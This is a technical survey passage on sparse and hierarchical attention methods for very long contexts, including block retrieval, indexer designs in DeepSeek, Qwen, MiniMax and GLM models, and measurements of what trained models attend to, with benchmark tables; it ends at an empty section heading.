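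| Training length | Blocks read | 4K tokens | 128K | 1M | 32M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 8 | 17.6 | 12.1 | not reported | not reported |
| 2,048 | 8 | 73.3 | 56.6 | not reported | not reported |
| 4,096 | 8 | 87.9 | 85.7 | 85.8 | 79.8 |
| 8,192 | 8 | 95.3 | 93.9 | 89.5 | 61.7 |
| 4,096 | 64 | 93.9 | 92.7 | 88.5 | 69.7 |

A text of 1,024 tokens has at most 15 earlier blocks, so choosing eight of them is easy, and the model trained at that length learned almost nothing about retrieval. A model that reads 64 blocks can read its whole 4,096-token training text without choosing. It still did better than the sparse model up to a million tokens and worse beyond that, so the evidence for enforced sparsity comes only from texts longer than that.

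The results for training on 8,192-token texts also fit the argument badly. That model did better than the one trained on 4,096 tokens for inputs of up to a million tokens, but scored 18 points lower at 32 million. Its scores at 32 million are consistent with only 20 prompts per task, so part of the gap may be noise.

Retrieving once every eight tokens, which would save computation, lowered the average score at 128,000 tokens from 86% to 55%. The score fell most, to 6%, when the model had to answer several queries.

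### HSA-UltraLong

Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) scaled the approach up in *Every Token Counts*. Their model, HSA-UltraLong, has eight billion parameters and activates about one billion of them for each token. They pretrained it on eight trillion tokens in texts of 16,000 tokens, then continued training on texts of 32,000. It finds a single needle in 16 million tokens, 500 times the length of its longest training texts, with almost perfect accuracy. It also scores above 90% on most of their retrieval tests at lengths up to 16 million tokens.

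When scaling up, Hu, Zhou and colleagues found that a larger sliding window interfered with learning to retrieve. Earlier models in this line had windows of 512 tokens, which is too small for good performance on ordinary tasks, so they wanted 4,096. Models trained from scratch with the larger window failed to generalise beyond it. They attribute this to the window already supplying nearly everything needed to predict the next token, so that good retrieval hardly ever lowers the loss. They solved the problem by adding a warm-up phase with a 512-token window and enough retrieved blocks to cover the whole text. Once the model could find needles far outside the window, they widened the window and cut the number of blocks.

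They tested this on models with half a billion parameters. After the warm-up, a model answered 66% of multi-query needle prompts at a million tokens. A model given a different warm-up, in which it had to repeat its own input, reached 93% but had a slightly higher perplexity on PG-19 (16.5 against 16.0). The full-attention baseline scored zero, but it was a weak baseline, scoring only 23% even at 8,000 tokens, half its training length.

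Training length alone did not determine how far the models generalised. After pretraining on ordinary text cut to 16,000 tokens, the large model's accuracy fell steadily as inputs grew longer. Hu, Zhou and colleagues attributed this to the text having few real dependencies that long. Training on another 175 billion tokens of long documents largely fixed the problem, but fine-tuning on short instructions can weaken long-range retrieval again.

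### Needles and documents

All the longest results come from synthetic retrieval, and in each case the researchers had trained the models on the kind of task they used to test them. Leng and colleagues fine-tuned on the RULER and bAbI tasks. Hu, Zhou and colleagues turned 1% of their training samples into needle tasks, and Hu, Wei and colleagues 5%. Small models otherwise don't follow instructions well enough to take the tests. But this training also teaches the model what a needle looks like, which is help it doesn't get from a user's question about a contract.

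*Hardware-aligned Hierarchical Sparse Attention for Efficient Long-term Memory Access* (2025), which introduced RAMba, reports perfect passkey retrieval at 64 million tokens, but falling accuracy as the text grows on harder synthetic tasks from RULER, where the model must find more than one thing.

HSA-UltraLong matched a standard transformer on ordinary benchmarks (an average of 57.3 against 56.6), but those benchmarks can't fill this gap. Hu, Wei and colleagues note that prompts in most of them rarely exceed 1,000 tokens, so a 4,096-token window covers them without any retrieval.

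In a more natural test from their own work, they converted Olmo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters, to a new form of block retrieval called HiLS and continued its training on 50 billion tokens at a length of 8,000. On RULER tasks with 128,000 tokens, the converted model scored 94.7%, while a version with full attention that got the same extra training scored zero. On LongBench, which uses real documents, the converted model scored 33.2 and the full-attention version with YaRN scored 31.7. This gap is much smaller than the one on RULER's needle-finding tasks, but most LongBench texts are far shorter than the lengths at which full attention breaks down.

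Comparisons between block methods are also unreliable. When models had to find a single needle in a text of the training length, NSA scored 97% in Hu, Zhou and colleagues' test, 49% in Hu, Wei and colleagues' and 23% in Leng and colleagues', although the three groups share members. Leng and colleagues' version of NSA used a plain average as its summary, which may be simpler than the original. Kubicek and colleagues probably made the most careful comparison. They ran all 13 RULER tasks on models trained on texts of up to 128,000 tokens, and at that length NSA scored 19.2% and full attention 34.7%.

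### What a summary can hide

A model computes each block's summary before later queries exist, so the summary has to capture what those queries will need. A block's share of full attention is proportional to $Z = \sum_j e^{a_j}$, where $a_j$ is the query's score for token $j$ in that block, so the best score for ranking blocks is $\ln Z$.

A summary that averages the keys gives the average of the $a_j$ instead. Suppose one block of 64 tokens contains a key that scores 14 while the other 63 score 0, and in another block every token scores 1. The averages are 0.22 and 1, so the model ranks the second block higher. But $\ln Z$ is 14.0 for the first and 5.2 for the second, so full attention would give the first block about 6,900 times as much weight.

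HiLS tries to estimate $\ln Z$ itself. It adds to each block a landmark token whose query assigns weights $p_j$ to the block's keys. The summary key is the weighted average $\sum_j p_j k_j$, and the model adds the entropy of the weights, $-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$, to the score. If the landmark puts all its weight on the important key, the first block scores 14, as it should. If it spreads the weight evenly, the block scores $0.22 + 4.16 = 4.4$ and ranks below the other block, which scores 5.2. The estimate can never exceed $\ln Z$, so its errors are always underestimates, which can make the model overlook an important block.

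In models with 345 million parameters and a training length of 8,000 tokens, this summary found a single needle 99% of the time at 512,000 tokens. An average of the keys found it 24% of the time, and the landmark's own key 83%. A closer copy of Landmark Attention, which uses the landmark's own key and lacks HiLS's small learned correction to the query that scores the blocks, found it 3% of the time. Hu, Wei and colleagues also tried ranking blocks by the exact value of $Z$, which requires computing full attention. This found every needle at 8,000 tokens but only 46% at 128,000. They suggest that the small weights on many irrelevant tokens add up until they outweigh the relevant ones, the same dilution problem that full attention has. Choosing the blocks that full attention would choose is therefore not always the right target.

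### The scan

Kubicek and colleagues point out that all of these models still score every summary for every token. With 64-token blocks, a model must score 500,000 summaries for a token at the end of a 32-million-token text before reading 512 tokens, so the scan is still quadratic. The quadratic scan matters little at moderate lengths. A small HiLS model read a 512,000-token input in 5.0 seconds, compared with 67 for full attention, and its time grew almost in proportion to the text. Full attention was faster below about 16,000 tokens.

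Few experiments measure speed at lengths where the scan takes most of the computation. Kubicek and colleagues list HSA-UltraLong's accuracy up to 16 million tokens but its speed only up to 256,000. Hu, Wei and colleagues propose an approximate nearest-neighbour search over the summaries, which would make total computation grow roughly as $L \log L$, but they did not build it. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an extension of Landmark Attention that shortens the scan by adding summaries of the summaries.

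The store also keeps growing, though more slowly than an ordinary KV cache. In HSA-UltraLong, all the retrieval layers share one set of keys and values from the middle of the network. If that set were as large as one layer's cache in Llama-3.1-8B, it would take up about 66 GB at 16 million tokens.

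## Measurements of what trained models read from a long context

Block retrieval saves work only if each query needs a small part of the past. The models in the previous section learned to read this way during training. Researchers can separately test whether queries in ordinary models with full attention also need only a small part. Without changing the model, they can record which keys each query weights, hide or move some of them, and measure the effect on the predictions.

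### How the top-p set grows

A query's top-p set is the smallest set of keys that together hold at least a fraction $p$ of its attention weight. If four keys have weights of 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05, the set for $p = 0.8$ contains the first two. Lufkin and colleagues measured these sets in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, on six novels at lengths up to about 256,000 tokens. The measurements cover the ten of the model's 40 layers that use full attention. For every $p$ below 1 that they plotted, the average size of the set grew as a power of the text's length, with an exponent below 1 that depended on $p$.

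They also fitted exponents to the number of blocks chosen by their tree-structured indexer, which approximates the top-p set. The model was solving competition mathematics problems with 16,000 to 64,000 tokens of reasoning. For 16-token blocks at the top of a two-level tree, their formula gives exponents of about 0.70 at $p = 0.7$, 0.74 at $p = 0.8$ and 0.82 at $p = 0.95$. With an exponent of 0.74, a text ten times as long needs about 5.5 times as many blocks. These counts pool choices from eight heads and come from a different kind of text, so they are only a rough guide to growth on novels.

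If a head's scores were independent draws from one bell curve, whatever the distance, its top-p set would grow in proportion to the text. The set grows more slowly than that, so something must favour a shrinking share of the keys. Lufkin and colleagues suggest that each new token adds less predictive information than the one before, which recalls Hilberg's power law. But they also observe that with rotary encoding most heads strongly favour recent tokens, while a few attend more evenly across the text. If a head attends only to recent tokens, its top-p set soon stops growing, whatever the text contains. Attention sinks could have a similar effect, since a head with 95% of its weight on a sink has a top-0.9 set of one key at any length. The growth exponent therefore depends on the model as well as the language.

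Results from a second model, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B, support this caution. The model has no explicit position encoding, and on the same novels its top-p sets also grew more slowly than the text. But the growth curved on logarithmic axes and fluctuated at long lengths, so a single power law fitted it less well. The two models differ in other ways, and Lufkin and colleagues don't claim that position encoding is the cause.

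The size of the set depends heavily on the task. At about 64,000 tokens, Lufkin and colleagues counted the 16-token blocks that held 90% of a head's attention weight, leaving out the first token and the current unfinished block. The table gives the median share and the number of tokens it amounts to.

| Text | Share of blocks | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RULER | 2.3% | about 1,500 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 11.7% | about 7,700 |
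| Novels | 15.0% | about 9,800 |

Models therefore spread their attention over five times as much text on code as on a needle test. A method that reads a fixed 512 tokens per query, as Leng and colleagues' models did, might do very well on RULER and still miss much of what full attention reads in a codebase. The model may also not need all of that attention weight. Lufkin and colleagues treat whatever lies outside the top-p set as noise, which they acknowledge is an assumption.

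### Small sets, wide coverage

Because each query reads so few keys, Lufkin and colleagues tested whether some keys go unread and could be deleted. On novels of 261,548 tokens, they combined the top-p sets of the last $W$ queries and calculated what fraction of the keys before those queries appeared in at least one set. As $W$ grew, the sets covered more of the cache, and eventually all of it. At the higher values of $p$ that they use in practice, the sets covered a substantial part of it.

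The end of this curve is not very informative, because as $W$ approaches the length of the text, the only key left to cover is the first token, which is usually a sink. Wide coverage is also weaker evidence than it looks, because 300 queries that each picked 1% of the keys at random would cover about 95% of them. The measurement shows that different queries weight different keys, but not that each of those keys changed a prediction.

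Oskin ran a more direct test on Mistral-7B with documents of a million tokens. He stored all the old keys and values, then capped the store at about half or a quarter of the document, deleting passages according to how much the model had used them. With the full store, the model recovered a hidden code in all 16 documents. With half the store it recovered 8, and with a quarter it recovered 5. Deleting passages at random would have kept about 8 and 4 of the codes. The record of past use didn't help because the model had never used any of the deleted passages, and it has no reason to attend to a passage that answers a question until someone asks the question.

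Storing less detail about each token is safer than dropping tokens. Each of Mistral's keys has 64 rotary pairs, and the fastest-turning ones are close to random noise at long distances. Oskin kept the 28 slowest pairs and rounded keys and values to four bits, which cut the store from 131 KB to 29 KB per token. The model still found the right code in all 16 documents of 32,000 tokens, even with two similar codes as decoys. With only 15 pairs, it missed the code in two of them. The average loss changed by less than 0.001 nats in all these tests, so it did not reveal the recall failures.

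Sparse reading also saves less when a graphics processor handles many queries together, as it often does, because it must load every block that any of them needs. Lufkin and colleagues compared how well a power law and a straight line describe the growth of the indexer's selections. For blocks of 8 tokens and groups of 16 queries, at $p = 0.9$, the straight line fitted better in only 4% of cases. For blocks of 256 tokens and groups of 256 queries, it fitted better in more than 99%. A straight line means that the selections grow in proportion to the text, so a method with large blocks and large groups of queries may lose the benefit of selections that grow more slowly than the text.

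### Where the attention weight goes

Oskin's study of Mistral-7B's 1,024 heads found about 60% of the attention weight on sinks and classified the rest by the type of token it fell on.

| What the head attends to | Share of weight outside sinks | Share of all weight |
|---|---|---|
| The current token and the 64 before it | 52.5% | 21% |
| Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% | 7% |
| Commas, articles and other function tokens 65 or more back | 17.3% | 7% |
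| Earlier occurrences of the current token, and tokens next to them | 5.9% | 2% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, matching brackets and similar | 5.8% | 2% |

Only about 7% of the attention weight goes to distant content, even when "distant" means as little as 65 tokens away. The distant function tokens seem to act like sinks. Oskin built a rule for predicting the next token from the attention to them, and it did worse than rules that used no attention.

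Few heads specialise. Outside the sinks, the median head gives only 23% of its weight to its most common type of token. But Oskin identified 16 "reader heads", nearly all in the middle layers, whose attention to distant tokens helps predict the next token. He started with a simple predictor based on word counts and added the rule "copy whatever followed the earlier occurrence that these heads attend to". The rule raised the predictor's agreement with Mistral's top choice by about 1.6 percentage points. Copying from the most recent occurrence instead raised it by 0.6 to 0.7 points, and the best method of choosing an occurrence from the text alone raised it by just under one point.

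The heads therefore seem to choose by more than matching words. In one passage, after "said the", they attended to "said my convict to the sergeant", hundreds of tokens earlier, and the next word was "sergeant". In most of the cases where the heads were right and a search for the longest matching phrase was wrong, the words before the two occurrences of the next word had nothing in common. But the median distance back to the chosen occurrence was only about 70 to 130 tokens, so these measurements are weak evidence about how models read at 100,000 tokens.

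### What attention weights can prove

A token's direct contribution to an attention head's output is its value vector multiplied by its attention weight. A weight of zero therefore means that the head took nothing directly from that token at that step. The token may still have influenced the head indirectly, if an earlier layer copied its content into another token that the head does read.

A large attention weight does not prove that the model extracts anything useful from the text it attends to. Attention sinks take most of the weight in Mistral-7B but contribute almost nothing. Oskin hid a seven-digit code in a long text and replaced the keys of the sentence containing it with artificial ones, giving every digit of the code the same key. That sentence received between 70% and 99% of the attention on distant text, but the model failed to return the code in all 16 trials. It also failed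 every time when the keys were real and the values were artificial.

Successful retrieval also does not need much of the total attention weight. When the model correctly read a code from a text of 128,000 tokens, the distant keys received an average of 6.7% of the weight, with a peak of 23.5% in layer 15. Ranking tokens by average weight would make these reads easy to miss.

Establishing what a model uses requires changing something and checking whether the answer changes. Oskin changed keys and values but did not switch off the reader heads, so his evidence that those heads do the reading remains indirect. Lufkin and colleagues' top-p sets, taken alone, have the same limitation because they describe weight, not effect.

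### Which predictions improve

Another test, which doesn't rely on attention weights, compares a model's loss on a token with and without the distant text. According to Oskin's summary, Sun and colleagues found in 2021 that models built for long contexts barely used distant text except to predict tokens they could copy from it.

Later models seem to benefit from long context on more tokens. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* measured three models' loss on each token while repeatedly doubling the context from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens. In almost all settings, more than 40% of tokens became easier to predict with each doubling, and these always outnumbered the tokens that became harder. The paper concludes that the overall gain is spread over many tokens rather than concentrated in a few.

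That conclusion is stronger than the count supports. If a longer context only slightly raised or lowered probabilities at random, about half the tokens would still improve. The useful evidence is that improvements outnumbered losses, but this doesn't show how large the changes were. Scheibner and colleagues also measured their size and found that widespread small gains and a growing group of near-certain tokens contributed about equally.

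In *What Is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?* (2025), Fang and colleagues used the same comparison to build LongPPL, a metric that selects which tokens to score by the difference between a model's predictions with a long and a short context. LongPPL offers no advantage when the whole text is short. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) tested it as an indicator of how well different styles of written reasoning work and found correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

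These methods identify which predictions benefit, but not what the model looked for in the earlier text. That requires questions with known answers.

### Finding by word and finding by description

Oskin hid a seven-digit code next to a distinctive word, along with three decoys in the same format, and asked for the code with two different questions. One used the word itself, and the other described the thing without using any content word from the hidden sentence, as if the text contained "cat" and the question used "pet". All three models had full attention over the text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the text included a worked example of the task.

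| Question and distance | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description, 1,000 tokens back | 95.1 | 88.9 | 98.8 |
| Description, 3,000 | 71.6 | 60.5 | 97.5 |
| Description, 5,000 | 63.0 | 44.4 | 84.0 |
| Description, 20,000 | not reported | 17.3 | 75.3 |
| Description, 32,000 (Mistral) or 128,000 (Llama) | 7.4 | 8.6 | 0 |
| The word itself, at the same long distance | 88.9 | 93.8 | 93.9 |

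Without the worked example, the two smaller models reached 11% and 16% at the long distances, still far below their scores with the word. The comparison is cleanest for the 70-billion-parameter model, because its background text was the same kind at all distances. That model handled descriptions well at 20,000 tokens and failed completely at 128,000, but the test doesn't show where between the two it began to fail.

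Dilution, where a weak match needs a larger margin because it has more rivals, doesn't seem to explain this. When Oskin moved the hidden sentence in Mistral's cache to just behind the most recent 8,192 tokens and reduced the competing text, the model found the code in 24 of 25 cases by the word but in only 1 of 25 by description. In Llama-3.1-8B, he also ranked passages by their content and placed the right one within reach every time, but the model never read it.

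The information was still available to the models. When Oskin asked them to name the described thing before giving the code, Mistral's correct answers rose from 9 to 56 out of 81 and Llama-3.1-8B's from 13 to 61. Once a model has written "cat", it can search for that word. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and Oskin did not measure whether training on longer texts teaches a model to find distant passages by meaning.

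In another test with three decoys, Oskin hid the right sentence from the model until a chosen point in the question. Mistral answered 75 of 81 questions correctly when the sentence became visible one token before the distinctive word, and none when it became visible one token after. Apparently the model searches the context using the query at the distinctive word, and the later tokens rely on the result.

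### An engine built on these findings

Oskin used these results to build an inference engine that runs Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with their weights unchanged, on texts far longer than a graphics processor can cache. It works as follows:

1. While reading the text, the model attends only to its most recent 8,192 tokens or so, plus the first 128 tokens and the attention sinks. The engine copies the keys and values that leave this window to the computer's main memory.
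2. The engine records unusual words in an index, with the sentences around their last 16 occurrences.
3. When a question arrives, the engine looks up its unusual words, along with 32 rare words from the recent text. It copies the keys and values of the matching sentences into a far window of 16,384 slots, and fills the remaining slots with older text, mostly the latest to leave the recent window.
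4. Only then does the model process the question, so the sentences are already there when it reaches the distinctive word.
5. If the model generates an unusual word in its answer, the engine fetches the sentences for that word, returns to the start of the question, and has the model process the question and the partial answer again. This takes 31 to 37 milliseconds.

Old keys can be moved to new positions because retrieval hardly depends on a distant key's position. In 7,500 trials, Mistral retrieved every hidden code after Oskin moved the keys to various positions within the model's training length, in some trials all to the same position. The engine therefore rotates each fetched key to a position used in training, which also avoids the unfamiliar distances that make full attention fail on long inputs.

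The engine found a single hidden code in 99 or 100 of 100 documents at every length from 32,000 to a million tokens. With three similar codes in the text, it picked the right one 88 to 100 times out of 100. On one Nvidia H200, it read a million tokens in about two minutes and then generated 149 tokens per second. The cache on the GPU stayed at about 25,000 tokens per layer, while the full store took up 128.5 GiB of main memory.

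On RULER, Llama-3.1-8B at 128,000 tokens scored 70.8 with the engine and 69.9 with full attention. A plain window of 24,576 tokens, about as much as the engine keeps on the processor, scored 21.9, so the retrieved sentences account for most of the result. At 128,000 tokens, the engine read the input 1.85 times as fast as the unmodified software.

Although the averages were equal, scores on individual tasks differed widely. The engine beat full attention by 10 to 13 points on several tasks that involve finding the values of named keys, where the word index is most useful. It did worse on two tasks that require following a chain of facts, scoring 62 against 82 on variable tracking and 41 against 60 on one of the two question-answering tasks. With Mistral-7B at 32,000 tokens, it averaged 67.8 against 75.5 for full attention. Counting frequent words was one of its worst tasks there, as expected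 of a method that reads only part of the text.

Oskin examined chains more closely with two-hop questions, in which the model must work out a word from one sentence and then use it to find a code elsewhere. Llama-3.1-8B answered 92 of 100 at 128,000 tokens, the same as with full attention. Mistral-7B answered 66 at 32,000 tokens, compared with 91 with full attention. Mistral produced the linking word in only 73 cases with the engine and 75 with the recent window alone, compared with 95 with full attention, so most of the loss came from the short recent window. Fetching the code was a smaller difficulty, because the engine looks up rare words from the recent text in advance, and these included the linking word in at least 97 of 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B often reached the code without writing the linking word, which it produced in only 52 of the 100 cases at 128,000 tokens.

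The engine still struggles with descriptions because it can look up a word but not a description. When the model first named the thing described, Llama-3.1-8B found the code in about 50 of 81 cases with the engine and 64 with full attention, while Mistral-7B found it in 36 with the engine and 59 with full attention. For Mistral, the older text that fills the far window often contained decoys, which the model read instead of the fetched sentence. Removing the decoys raised its score with the engine from 36 to 45.

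## Sparse attention from one to ten million tokens

Oskin added sparse reading to models that their developers had trained with full attention. Several companies now build it into the models they release. DeepSeek made a million-token context the default for all its official services in April 2026, with DeepSeek-V4, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *千万token下，比DeepSeek式稀疏注意力再快22倍* (2026). MiniMax published the design of its M3 model in June, and Z.ai and the Qwen team followed in August with GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. All four models store the whole text in some form and let each query read a small part of it.

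Attending to a small part of the context can be enough if it is the right part. The same article describes a test in which Kubicek and colleagues let each query of Qwen3.8-27B attend to only the 512 most relevant keys. The model kept 98% of its full-attention score on RULER at 128,000 tokens. Finding those 512 keys exactly requires computing full attention, so a practical model needs a way to approximate the selection with less computation.

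### DeepSeek's indexer

DeepSeek introduced its guessing method with the V3.2 model in 2025. Each layer that uses it has an indexer, a small second attention mechanism with its own queries and keys. For the current token $t$, the indexer scores each earlier token $s$ as

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{h} w_{t,h}\, \text{ReLU}(q_{t,h} \cdot k_s)$$

where $h$ runs over the indexer's heads, the weight $w_{t,h}$ depends on the current token, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each earlier token has a single indexer key, which all the heads share. The layer then runs ordinary attention over the $k$ tokens with the highest scores. In Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which uses this design, $k$ is 2,048.

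*Position-Skipped Distillation of Sparse-Attention Indexers* (2026) defines the ideal score for a token as the total weight that all the heads of full attention would give it. That score is available during training but not during use, because computing it requires the full attention that the indexer is meant to avoid. The next-token loss can't train the indexer directly because choosing the top $k$ is not differentiable (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *MiniMax Sparse Attention*).

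Developers therefore train the indexer to imitate full attention, which is a form of distillation. The Qwen Team's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes the steps for an indexer that scores groups of four tokens:

1. For each query, add up the full-attention weights of all the heads and normalise them, which gives a probability for every earlier token.
2. Take the largest probability in each group of four tokens and normalise again.
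3. Train only the indexer, until the softmax of its scores is close to these probabilities.
4. Switch the model to sparse reading and train the model and the indexer together.

The third step used about 2 billion tokens and the fourth about 200 billion, all in sequences of 256,000 tokens. When the Qwen team switched on sparse reading in a smaller model after the third step, without the fourth, its RULER scores dropped clearly. A short period of joint training restored them.

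### Compressing before searching

DeepSeek-V4 shortens the search by merging every four tokens into one entry, a learned weighted average over those four tokens and the four before them (DeepSeek-AI, *DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). The indexer scores the merged entries and picks 512 of them in the smaller Flash model, or 1,024 in the Pro model. These layers alternate with others that merge 128 tokens into one entry and read all the entries, since a million tokens become only about 7,800. Both kinds of layer also read the last 128 tokens uncompressed.

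Each compressed entry serves as both key and value. It consists of 512 numbers, 64 stored at 16 bits and the rest at 8 bits, for a total of 576 bytes. This works out to 144 bytes per token in one kind of layer and 4.5 in the other. For a million tokens, the compressed entries of DeepSeek-V4-Flash take up about 3 GB, compared with 131 GB for the cache of Llama-3.1-8B.

DeepSeek-AI trained the models on sequences that grew from 4,000 tokens to a million, so the models don't have to extrapolate to handle a million-token input. It introduced sparse attention when the sequences reached 64,000 tokens, after a long period of training with full attention and a short warm-up for the indexer.

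The Qwen team's version also merges indexer keys in groups of four, by plain averaging, but keeps the underlying keys and values for every token. Its indexer has four heads, compared with 64 in DeepSeek's. Each query selects at most 512 groups, or 2,048 tokens. The table shows results for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with full attention and with this method. MRCR is an OpenAI test in which the model must retrieve a particular one of several similar passages, here eight, from a long conversation.

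| Test and length | Full attention | Sparse attention |
|---|---|---|
| RULER, up to 128,000 tokens | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| RULER, 512,000 to 1 million | 90.1 | 93.0 |
| MRCR, 128,000 | 97.1 | 96.0 |
| MRCR, 256,000 | 94.2 | 93.0 |
| MRCR, 512,000 | 30.7 | 40.5 |
| MRCR, 1 million | 20.7 | 26.4 |

Sparse attention barely hurts the model at short lengths and helps at long ones, perhaps because it removes some of the dilution. But both versions fail most of the MRCR questions beyond 256,000 tokens, the length of the sequences the Qwen team used to train the sparse attention. A RULER score of 93 near a million tokens therefore doesn't guarantee careful reading at that length.

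MiniMax's method selects larger units, blocks of 128 tokens. Its indexer scores every key, gives each block the highest score inside it, and picks 16 blocks separately for each group of query heads. Lai and colleagues tested this on a model with 109 billion parameters. After they converted a pretrained full-attention model to the method and trained it further on long texts, it scored 72.1 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, against 72.0 for full attention. At a million tokens, they measured attention to be 14.2 times as fast in prefill and 7.6 times as fast in decode, but they tested accuracy only up to 128,000 tokens.

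### What the scan costs

All these indexers still score the whole past for every query. MiniMax's operation counts show what follows from that. For a text of $N$ tokens, full attention takes $2 H_q d\, N^2$ operations, where $H_q$ is the number of query heads and $d$ their dimension. The sparse version takes

$$H_{kv}\, d_{\text{idx}}\, N^2 + 4 H_q d\, N \cdot 2{,}048$$

where $H_{kv}$ is the number of head groups and $d_{\text{idx}}$ the dimension of the indexer. With 64 heads of dimension 128, four groups and an indexer dimension of 128, full attention takes $16{,}384\,N^2$ operations and the indexer alone $512\,N^2$. At a million tokens the total saving is a factor of 28.4, which is the figure Lai and colleagues report, and the indexer accounts for almost 90% of what remains. Since $16{,}384 / 512 = 32$, the method can never save more than a factor of 32, however long the text.

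DeepSeek-V4-Flash also computes far more dot products to choose entries than to read them. At the end of a million-token text, each query scores 250,000 merged entries with 64 indexer heads, which takes 16 million dot products. The attention heads then read the 512 chosen entries with about 33,000. The imbalance in time is much smaller because the indexer works in 4-bit arithmetic. *AttentionIndex* (Park and Hwu, 2026) measured the time on eight Nvidia B200 processors. Choosing the keys took 53% of the whole model's prefill time at a million tokens in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 58% in GLM-5.3.

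By ten million tokens, choosing the keys takes up almost all of a sparse layer's prefill time. Kubicek and colleagues put the share at 98% for one sparse layer of GLM-5.3-Flash. If choosing the keys took no time, that layer would run 58 times as fast in prefill and 8.9 times as fast in decode.

Several layers can share one selection to reduce the scan, as in GLM-5.3. The Qwen team found that this works less well when other kinds of layer separate the attention layers. Sharing one selection between two attention layers halved the indexer's time but left RULER scores below those of full attention. Merging keys in groups of four cut the time to a quarter with no loss.

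### Hybrids

In a hybrid model, most layers have a fixed-size memory and a few keep attention over the whole text. Three of every four layers in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next use Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent design based on the delta rule. The Qwen team keeps attention in the fourth because a fixed-size state cannot retrieve individual tokens exactly. Sparse attention replaced full attention in the attention layers late in pretraining. According to 机器之心, GLM-5.3-Flash is the first GLM model to mix sparse with linear attention.

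The Qwen team compared three models with 25 billion parameters, each trained on 480 billion tokens. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid averaged 53.8 on nine standard benchmarks, compared with 51.2 for a hybrid with 128-token sliding windows and 49.9 for a model with full attention throughout. These benchmarks use short prompts, so they don't measure recall at a million tokens. Leaving the rotary encoding out of the attention layers hardly changed pretraining results, but after later training stages the model was much more likely to generate text without stopping.

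MiniMax has tried all three approaches. Its MiniMax-01 models, from early 2025, combined linear attention with some full-attention layers. Later that year its M2 model went back to full attention in every layer. The company explained that its hybrid had matched full attention on standard benchmarks but done worse on multi-step reasoning at a larger scale. With M3 it chose sparse attention, which keeps the softmax. Lai and colleagues say they did this to reuse as much existing software and hardware as possible.

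### Grouping keys by similarity

An indexer can avoid scoring every key by scoring groups first, then only the keys in the best groups. HiSA, a method from 2026, does this with blocks of neighbouring tokens. It summarises each block by the average of its keys, which can hide an important key. Longer texts also have more blocks competing for the same number of places. Park and Hwu found that when HiSA could examine 8,192 candidates, it found 84% of the keys that GLM-5.3's own indexer would choose in texts of 16,000 tokens, but only 42% in texts of 256,000.

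Their alternative, AttentionIndex, groups similar keys wherever they occur in the text. New keys first enter an open window, where they are available to every query. Once the window holds 1,024 keys, the method sorts them into eight clusters, and every 16,384 tokens it regroups the keys from the whole text. Each query uses only clusters built from the text before it, because a cluster's centre is an average of its keys and could otherwise leak information from later tokens into the choice of keys.

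On GLM-5.3 at a million tokens, AttentionIndex found 87% of the right keys, and HiSA found 70% when set to run at about the same speed. Prefill was 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast as with a full scan. The table gives accuracy when both methods could examine about 24,000 candidates.

| GLM-5.3 | Full scan | HiSA | AttentionIndex |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, 128,000 to 512,000 tokens | 81.8 | 62.6 | 77.5 |
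| LongBench v2 | 63.8 | 61.0 | 61.7 |

When sparse attention misses keys, scores fall a lot on RULER but little on LongBench v2, whose texts are mostly shorter. Park and Hwu suggest that LongBench v2 questions may also depend more on reasoning than on finding the right passage. The computation for each query still grows in proportion to the length of the text, since a million tokens make about 7,800 clusters and ten million make about 78,000.

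### Latent Sparse Attention

Kubicek and colleagues' method, Latent Sparse Attention, also groups keys by similarity, and it can arrange the groups in a tree. For a pretrained model it works like this:

1. Project each attention key to 64 numbers, scale it to length 1, and add up every four neighbouring keys.
2. After every 512 tokens, sort these sums into 64 buckets of about eight tokens each. The sorting starts with every sum in its own bucket and repeatedly merges the buckets that lie closest together.
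3. Store the centre of each bucket and the positions of its tokens. The bucket never changes afterwards.
4. For each new token, combine the queries of all the heads into one query of 64 numbers and score the bucket centres.
5. Read the tokens in the best buckets until there are 4,096 of them, along with the first four tokens and the most recent 512.

In the flat version, a query scores every centre. In the tree version, the model repeatedly merges buckets into larger ones, about four at a time, and a query starts at the top and follows the best 2,048 branches down. I estimate from the published sizes that a query at the end of ten million tokens scores about 43,000 centres in the tree version, compared with 1.25 million in the flat version.

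 Levels must run one after another, though, which is slow on a graphics processor.

To adapt a model, Kubicek and colleagues trained only the two projections in each layer and a scaling constant, on 352 million tokens. The table shows the speedup on Nvidia H200 processors from replacing GLM-5.3-Flash's original sparse attention with the flat version.

| Measurement | 512,000 tokens | 1 million | 10 million |
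|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, one attention layer | 2.1 | 3.5 | 22.7 |
| Time to first token, whole model, text divided among 8 GPUs | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Time to first token, whole model, each layer's arithmetic divided among GPUs | 1.2 | 1.5 | 5.8 |

At ten million tokens, decode for one layer was 4.6 times as fast. The whole model gains less because most of its layers are not attention layers. With the text divided among the GPUs, the wait for the first token at ten million tokens fell from about seven and a half minutes to under three and a half. On Qwen3.8-27B, which has full attention in its attention layers, the wait fell from 76 minutes to about eight, a factor of 9.2. A plain scan of four-token blocks already cut it by a factor of 8.0 on the same servers.

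The factor of 22.7 comes from the flat version, whose total computation still grows with the square of the text's length. The flat version improves on the original indexer by a constant factor, because it scores half as many entries and each entry has half as many numbers. Kubicek and colleagues predict that the tree version will become faster than the flat version at prefill only beyond ten million tokens.

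### Accuracy at ten million tokens

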